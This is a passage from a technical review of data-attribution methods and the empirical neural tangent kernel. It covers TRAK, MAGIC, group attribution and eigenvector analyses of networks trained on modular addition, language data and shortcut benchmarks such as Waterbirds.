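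Averaging over networks accounts for much of TRAK's performance. Attributions from a single network scored only 0.096 on cats and dogs, partly because they are tested against the average behaviour of networks with different seeds, and one network's kernel is a noisy guide to that average. The way of averaging also matters. When Park and colleagues averaged the networks' kernels and computed one set of attributions from the result, the score was 0.120 instead of 0.499. They conclude that an ensemble of kernel predictors describes the trained model better than a predictor with a single kernel.

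The kernel must also be computed late enough in training. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller projection, the score was 0.100 for networks stopped after one pass through the data, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. Because the gains shrink as training continues, partly trained networks can substitute for fully trained ones to save compute.

### Removing the examples that a method names

The linear datamodeling score uses random subsets of the training set, so it doesn't quite match the experiment described at the start. A random half leaves out all ten of the named deer pictures only about once in a thousand draws. Park and colleagues therefore also deleted the top-ranked examples on purpose.

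One experiment tested TRAK on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, the researchers removed 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. Removing the pairs chosen by TRAK reduced the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36 on a normalised scale. Removing the most similar training pairs instead reduced it by only 0.11, and removing those chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

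A second experiment involved 50 facts that a small language model, mT5, had learned during fine-tuning. Each training text was labelled with the facts it expressed. Deleting every text labelled with one of the 50 facts reduced accuracy by only 12%. Deleting the texts with the most similar wording reduced it by 10%, and deleting those with the highest TRAK scores reduced it by 34%. The TRAK set was larger than the labelled set (17,914 texts against 10,780), but about the same size as the set chosen by wording.

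Yet TRAK was worse than the word-matching search at finding the texts that state a fact. A text can support an answer without being the reason the model gives it. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine several facts or learn from sentence patterns. For example, a text about Bulgarians could teach it to call a person from Korea "Korean". Errors in the labels may also contribute to TRAK's worse result.

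### Differentiating through training

Newer methods avoid the kernel approximation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss, so that wᵢ = 1 is ordinary training and wᵢ = 0 removes the example. The trained network's output for a test image is then a function of these weights. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of this function with respect to each weight, at the point where all weights are 1, and uses the sum of the derivatives for a group of examples to predict the effect of removing that group.

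To find the derivative, the program works backwards through the training run, starting with the gradient of the test image's loss with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it records how the weights of that step's examples affected the loss, then converts the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the step. This accounts for how each update changed all later updates.

The path formulas leave out these later effects. In the earlier example of two identical pictures, where each step removes 90% of the remaining error, the formulas credit the first picture with 0.90 and the second with 0.09 after one step on each. But if the pictures have weights w₁ and w₂, the remaining error is (1 − 0.9w₁)(1 − 0.9w₂), and at full weight the derivative of the output with respect to either weight is 0.09. This matches the effect of removing one picture, which lowers the output from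 0.99 to 0.90. Removing both pictures lowers the output by 0.99, but the sum of the derivatives predicts a drop of only 0.18.

Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the test by using the same random seed in every retraining run, so that only the training subset varies. This tests whether a method can predict what this particular network would have become with other data, which a surrogate for one network should also predict. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The existing methods included TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence-function method with a better approximation of curvature. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had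 the wrong order of magnitude.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation when there are many outputs to explain, because each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the network. The method also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first is enough to fix this, but the attributions then exclude whatever the network learned in those steps.

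*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for many test examples. One backward pass can compute the derivative of any weighted sum of test losses, so the method estimates the individual derivatives from those of a few sums chosen to be informative. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 1% of the training data removed, 100 passes gave a score of 0.454, and one pass per image gave 0.909.

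A second version of their method, designed to recover the whole table of derivatives, had a smaller overall error (0.16 of the table's size, against 0.78 for the first version) but a linear datamodeling score of only 0.343. These two reasonable measures can rank the same sets of attributions in opposite orders because the overall error depends mostly on the test images with the largest derivatives, while the linear datamodeling score counts every image equally.

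### Groups of examples

TRAK and MAGIC both add up separate effects, so neither can represent two pictures that replace each other. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole group at once. They treat the network as a Gaussian process whose kernel is the eNTK at the trained parameters. Such a process gives every prediction a variance,

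v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x),

where σ² is the assumed noise in the targets. The score of a group is the increase in uncertainty when it is missing: half the logarithm of the variance without the group divided by the variance with all the data.

In the earlier example of two nearly identical pictures, the noise variance is 0.01 and a photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself. The photograph's variance is 0.190 with both pictures, 0.198 with one and 1 with neither. Removing one picture scores 0.02, and removing both scores 0.83. The score for removing both accounts for the fact that either picture can substitute for the other, which a sum of separate effects would miss.

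Calculating it for many groups takes too long, so Tailor and colleagues also use the information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. They prove that the two scores rank groups of the same size alike when the assumed noise is large and one group clearly scores highest. With little noise, the scores can differ greatly. Training on one of the two pictures alone gives an information gain of 0.81, although removing that picture loses only 0.02, because either picture is enough without the other.

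Tailor and colleagues report competitive results in tests that remove the top-ranked group and retrain. But the labels don't affect the score, because the variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the targets. A picture of an antelope gets the same score whether it is labelled "deer" or "antelope". The score is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a training picture supports or opposes an answer. It measures how much the surrogate relies on a group, not the change in the network's output.

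*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* handles interactions differently, with a kernel that, unlike the tangent kernel, compares training sets instead of inputs. A list of zeros and ones shows which tasks each training set includes, and the similarity of two lists falls exponentially with the number of entries in which they differ. A regression with this kernel predicts a model's performance from the list. The method uses gradients only to estimate the results of training on each subset of tasks without retraining.

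This kernel can represent combined effects that a sum can't. Across four settings, it reduced prediction error by a factor of two to more than four relative to a linear surrogate, and its correlation with the effects of removing single tasks was 25% higher than that of existing methods. The study also proves that a linear surrogate's weights are close to the influence functions when interactions between tasks are weak. These results support modelling interactions, but they are not evidence about surrogates that explain decisions through similarities between inputs.

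### How much of the error comes from linearization

MAGIC and TRAK both assume that the output is linear in the data weights, and TRAK also assumes that it is linear in the parameters. MAGIC's scores therefore reflect the error from the first assumption alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MAGIC's exact derivatives scored 0.909 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on simple stories, both scores were above 0.99. Adding up the separate effects of training examples thus causes little error in that fine-tuning experiment and for small removals, but noticeable error when an image classifier loses more of its data.

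Additivity does not explain most of TRAK's error. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training examples removed, something else must cause the gap between about 0.25 and 0.96. Linearization in the parameters is an obvious candidate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* proves that linearization can cause an error as large as the influence itself, while the Newton step adds very little error.

Its simulation of a three-class problem with 200 parameters suggests that this error is less damaging than it sounds. The table compares each training example's influence on itself with its influence on unrelated inputs. A ratio above 1 means that even weak self-influences (the 5th percentile) exceed strong influences on unrelated inputs (the 95th percentile).

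| Estimate | Self-influence, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearized model, refitted | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Newton step | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projection to 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projection to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projection to 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearization inflated strong influences by a factor of 1.6 and weak ones by a similar factor, 1.8, so it distorted their size more than their order. Most of that distortion does not affect a rank correlation. Projection did more harm because it shrank large influences faster than small ones.

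These proportions may not hold for real networks. The main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, but the ResNet-9 of Chen and colleagues has ten million parameters for 50,000 images. Projecting its gradients to 20,000 dimensions would keep only 0.2% of their dimensions, yet TRAK works to some extent with projections of that size. Park and colleagues found that the score rises and then falls as the number of dimensions grows, perhaps because a strong projection acts like a penalty on the fit.

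Other causes are unrelated to the accuracy of the Taylor expansion near θ*. TRAK uses the kernel from the end of training, so it misses how different data would have changed the features early on. Park and colleagues name this as a possible source of the remaining gap. Ilyas and Engstrom's test also puts TRAK at a disadvantage because it fixes the seed. Effects specific to that seed are part of the correct answer in this test, but TRAK removes them by averaging over networks trained with different seeds. In the older test, such effects count as noise.

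Fine-tuned language models suggest a further cause. Their kernels often barely change, so a frozen kernel should work well, but existing methods failed completely on Gemma-2B. TRAK's formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and fine-tuning often stops long before then. In a linearized network that trains for only a short time t, example i adds about ηt K₀(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ)) to the output, where K₀ and f₀ are the kernel and output before training. This expression has no inverse matrix because training is too short for the other examples to compensate for a removed one, so an example's share of the output equals the effect of removing it. The inverse matrix becomes correct only as training converges. A removal formula that assumes convergence can therefore fail even when the network is almost exactly linear. Retraining the linearized network on the same subsets, with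 the same seed and number of steps, would separate this error from the error of linearization.

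## Checks against networks whose algorithm is known

A surrogate could correctly predict a network's outputs and the effects of retraining, yet compute its answers differently from the network. Checking for this requires knowing the network's algorithm, which nobody knows for most networks. But researchers have worked out the algorithms of a few small networks, so they can test whether the kernel reveals them.

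### Eigenvectors as patterns over the data

These tests use the eigenvectors of the eNTK. For N inputs, the kernel is an N-by-N matrix, so each eigenvector is a pattern over the data set, with one entry per input. The entries might be positive for pictures of deer and negative for pictures of horses. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are candidates for features, the properties that a network detects in its inputs. Under lazy training, the network learns these patterns fastest.

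Suppose the training set has four pictures: a deer and a horse with a red border, and a deer and a horse with a blue border. Two different pictures have a similarity of 0.2 if only their borders match, −0.2 if only their animals match and −1 if neither matches. Each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself. The similarity matrix's eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) separates red borders from blue ones and has an eigenvalue of 2.4. Its eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1) separates deer from horses and has an eigenvalue of 1.6.

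If the four targets are 1, 0, 0 and −1, kernel regression outputs 1 for a new picture of a deer with a red border. The training pictures contribute 0.52, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.52 to this output. Grouping the same sum by eigenvector, as Tsilivis and Kempe do, gives 0.5 from the border and 0.5 from the animal. This second breakdown shows which features of the pictures matter, which the first does not, but it no longer shows which pictures the network learned from. Someone also has to recognise what each eigenvector represents.

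### A network that adds numbers modulo 29

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compares eigenvectors with features that were already known. One of the test networks follows a design from Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). It takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 28 and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 29, so 20 and 15 give 6. Each number is entered as a list of 29 entries, with a one in the number's own position and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs don't encode numerical order. The network has 512 hidden units, which square their inputs, and one output for each possible answer.

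Such networks memorise their training pairs long before they can add unseen pairs correctly. Their accuracy on these unseen pairs later jumps from 0% to 100%, a delayed change known as grokking. In Lin's main run, the jump happened after about 90 passes through the data.

After grokking, the network represents numbers as waves. A hidden unit adds cos(ωa) and cos(ωb), where ω = 2πk/29 for a frequency k between 1 and 14, and squares the result. The square contains the term

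2 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)) + cos(ω(a − b)).

The network needs only the wave in a + b. Units with the same frequency but shifted waves can cancel the other terms in the output. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proves that six units per frequency are enough to cancel them in a network of the same form. The score for an answer c is then proportional to the sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over all 14 frequencies, which is 14 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

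Lin computed the after-kernel for all 841 pairs and found two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. Each block is the right size for two families of waves, because 14 frequencies with a cosine and a sine each give 28 waves per family. Lin compared a block with a family by summing the squared inner products between their directions, which gives 28 if the block contains the whole family. One block scored 27.54 for waves in a and b separately, and the other scored 26.53 for waves in a + b and a − b. Random directions scored about 1.8, close to the expected value of 28 × 56/841 = 1.86. Networks that added modulo 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

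Single eigenvectors did not match single waves because the eigenvalues within a block are almost equal, so each eigenvector can be a mixture of several waves. Lin recovered the individual waves by sorting the directions in each block by smoothness, but this required knowing which families to look for.

These scores are weaker evidence for waves than they appear. Combinations of the 28 waves in a can produce any pattern that depends only on a and averages to zero. The first block's score therefore shows that it contains patterns in a alone and in b alone, not that the network represents them as waves. This block is also present before training. Lin explains that the first layer's part of the kernel is nonzero only when two pairs share a number in the same position, and that random weights treat all numbers roughly alike. The block's match with the waves therefore comes from the architecture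 and the data, not from training.

The second block forms during training. Its eigenvalues jump when the network groks, while its eigenvectors begin to align earlier and continue afterwards. Half of this match is ambiguous, because a kernel that only encoded the labels would also contain every pattern that depends on a + b. The patterns in a − b are more informative because the labels don't determine them. For example, 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 have the same label, but a − b is −1 in the first and 3 in the second. Squaring a sum of waves produces these patterns, so their presence is good evidence that the kernel reflects the network's algorithm.

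### Matching features without matching the function

The initial kernel already contains the patterns in a and b almost perfectly, but it is a very poor surrogate for the trained network. In a very wide network with random weights, the similarity of two pairs depends only on which of their numbers match. Suppose 3 + 4 is missing from the training set. The pairs most similar to it are those that share one of its numbers, such as 3 + 9 and 5 + 4, and all other pairs have the same, lower similarity. None of the most similar pairs has the answer 7, so they support every answer except the correct one.

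*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a network in the kernel regime must train on a constant fraction of all possible pairs to learn modular addition, because the kernel treats all numbers alike. Networks that leave this regime can generalize from far fewer pairs. The kernel at initialization can therefore fail at a task the network solves, even if its eigenvectors match known features.

In a plain-language account, *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* (2025), Lin presents the empirical NTK hypothesis, a conjecture that regression on the after-kernel can closely approximate a network even when the kernel has changed a great deal. Lin doesn't claim that the initial kernel describes the trained network.

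The two blocks make the hypothesis plausible for modular addition. If the after-kernel contained only these 112 directions and a constant, regression would fit 113 coefficients for each answer, and a random half of the 841 pairs should be enough to determine them. But the real kernel has other directions too, and the regression's predictions depend on the eigenvalues as well as the eigenvectors, so only a direct comparison of outputs can show whether the regression matches the network.

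### A transformer with a different algorithm

Lin also trained a small transformer on the same task, using half of the pairs. Transformers learn to add with only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In the main run they were 1 and 12. Two frequencies are enough because, if both waves have the same strength, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.38.

The eigenvalues of different layers differed by orders of magnitude, so the layer with the largest eigenvalues would have dominated the kernel of the whole network. Lin therefore computed a separate kernel for each part of the network. The table shows the overlap with waves at the two frequencies the network used, with a maximum of 4.

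| Part of the network | Eigenvectors | Waves in a and b | Waves in a + b | Waves in a − b | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output matrices) | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Input to the hidden units | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Output of the hidden units | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Output of the hidden units | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
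| Final layer | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Final layer | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because neither the data nor the labels favour frequencies 1 and 12, so they must come from the trained network. Waves in a − b are almost absent from the kernel, which also distinguishes this network from the one that squares its inputs. Closer to the output, the leading eigenvectors change from waves in the separate numbers to waves in their sum, following the order of the computation.

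Much of this result doesn't depend on gradients, however. Lin's formulas show that the kernel of the final layer is the conjugate kernel, and that the kernel for the output of the hidden units is also an inner product of activations, apart from a constant factor for each class. An ordinary analysis of the activations would therefore have found the patterns in the last four rows of the table. Only the first two rows also depend on how later parts of the network use the activations.

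Four more runs gave less uniform results. For the kernel at the input to the hidden units, the overlap ranged from 68% of the maximum, in a run with 67% test accuracy, to 96% in a run with perfect accuracy. The eigenvalues did not consistently drop sharply, so a researcher could not have used them to decide how many eigenvectors to examine. Lin could choose the number because the frequencies were known.

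The choice of classes and scaling also matters. A researcher must combine the classes of the full eNTK into a single table before computing eigenvectors. In an earlier test on a network that compresses 50 known features into a smaller hidden layer, Lin reported a match after rescaling the kernel by each feature's importance in the training loss. This information is not usually available when a network's features are unknown.

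### Networks without a known algorithm

Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 270 million parameters, has no complete known algorithm to check against, so Lin labelled excerpts from simple children's stories by the grammar of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. For each property, Lin looked for the eigenvector that best separated excerpts with the property from those without it. The baseline used the same number of principal components of the activations, the directions in which the activations vary most.

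The measure is the probability that a random excerpt with the property scores higher than a random excerpt without it, so 0.5 is chance. In one draw of excerpts, the best eigenvector reached 0.980 for the past tense and 0.862 for pronouns, compared with 0.960 and 0.776 for the best principal component. Across three repeat draws, the eigenvectors did better in 36 of 41 comparisons, with an average lead of about 0.03.

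Choosing the best of many directions inflates the scores of both methods. If a property had only 30 positive examples, the best of 100 random directions would typically reach about 0.63. The eigenvectors did much better than that, but they have an advantage over the principal components because tangent features are gradients of the model's next-word predictions, and the labels describe that word. Activations also carry information about the rest of the excerpt, which may account for more of their variation.

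The match with grammar is also only a correlation. A direction can separate nouns from other words without the model using it to choose a noun. Testing whether the model uses the direction would require changing the model's activity along it and checking whether its word choice changes accordingly.

Physicists have interpreted eigenvectors in a similar way. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) examines networks that reconstruct the distribution of particles inside the proton. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were orthogonal to the changes in the reconstructed function that don't affect any measured quantity. Kaplan and colleagues found fewer than ten eigenvalues between a million and a billion in their superconductor network, and they interpret the corresponding directions as the network's most significant features. Both results suggest that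 a few directions dominate, but they don't show how the networks combine them.

### Shortcut features

A network often relies on a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water, so a network can do well by using the background. Eigenvectors might show whether the network used the bird or the water.

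Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this for linear networks, whose kernel is proportional to the inner product of the raw inputs. The training data form clusters around several centres. Suppose the centres are at right angles to one another, a cluster contains a share π of the data, its centre is at distance m from zero, and the average variance in each direction is σ². The eigenvalue for the cluster's direction and the size of its weight in the trained network are then

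λ = σ² + πm² and w = πm/(σ² + πm²).

Suppose each of two labels has one cluster with the shortcut, containing 47.5% of the data, and one without it, containing 2.5%. If m = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the shortcut direction 4.6 times as fast. The imbalance remains after training to convergence, when the weights are 0.83 and 0.20. The network then misclassifies about 30% of the examples without the shortcut, compared with 1.5% of those with it. If σ² were 0.001, the final weights would be almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96.

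Lim and colleagues use this result to question the common explanation that shortcuts arise because training pushes examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. A strong penalty on large outputs is meant to prevent this, but they prove that it gives a linear network the same boundary as training with squared loss, which still favours the shortcut.

To test real networks, they measure how strongly a label g, with an entry of 1 or −1 for each picture, aligns with the leading eigenvectors of the eNTK. They call this measure availability:

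A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm of the kernel matrix. In the example with four pictures, the border has an availability of 0.83 and the animal 0.55. For a pretrained ResNet18 trained further on Waterbirds or on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, the shortcut label had a higher availability than the true label.

This result partly follows from the method, because Lim and colleagues found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images. An after-kernel tends to align with what its network has learned to predict, so a label chosen to match the predictions should score well. A test with handwritten digits avoids this problem because the researchers planted the shortcut, a small patch in the corner of the image. Availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

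A large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a large influence on the answer. In the linear example, moving the centre of a shortcut cluster from distance 1 to distance 3 raises its eigenvalue from 0.575 to 4.375 but lowers its weight from 0.83 to 0.33. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this could make eigenvalues less useful for judging how much a trained network relies on a shortcut. They also warn that availability may not reveal a shortcut when a stronger one is present.
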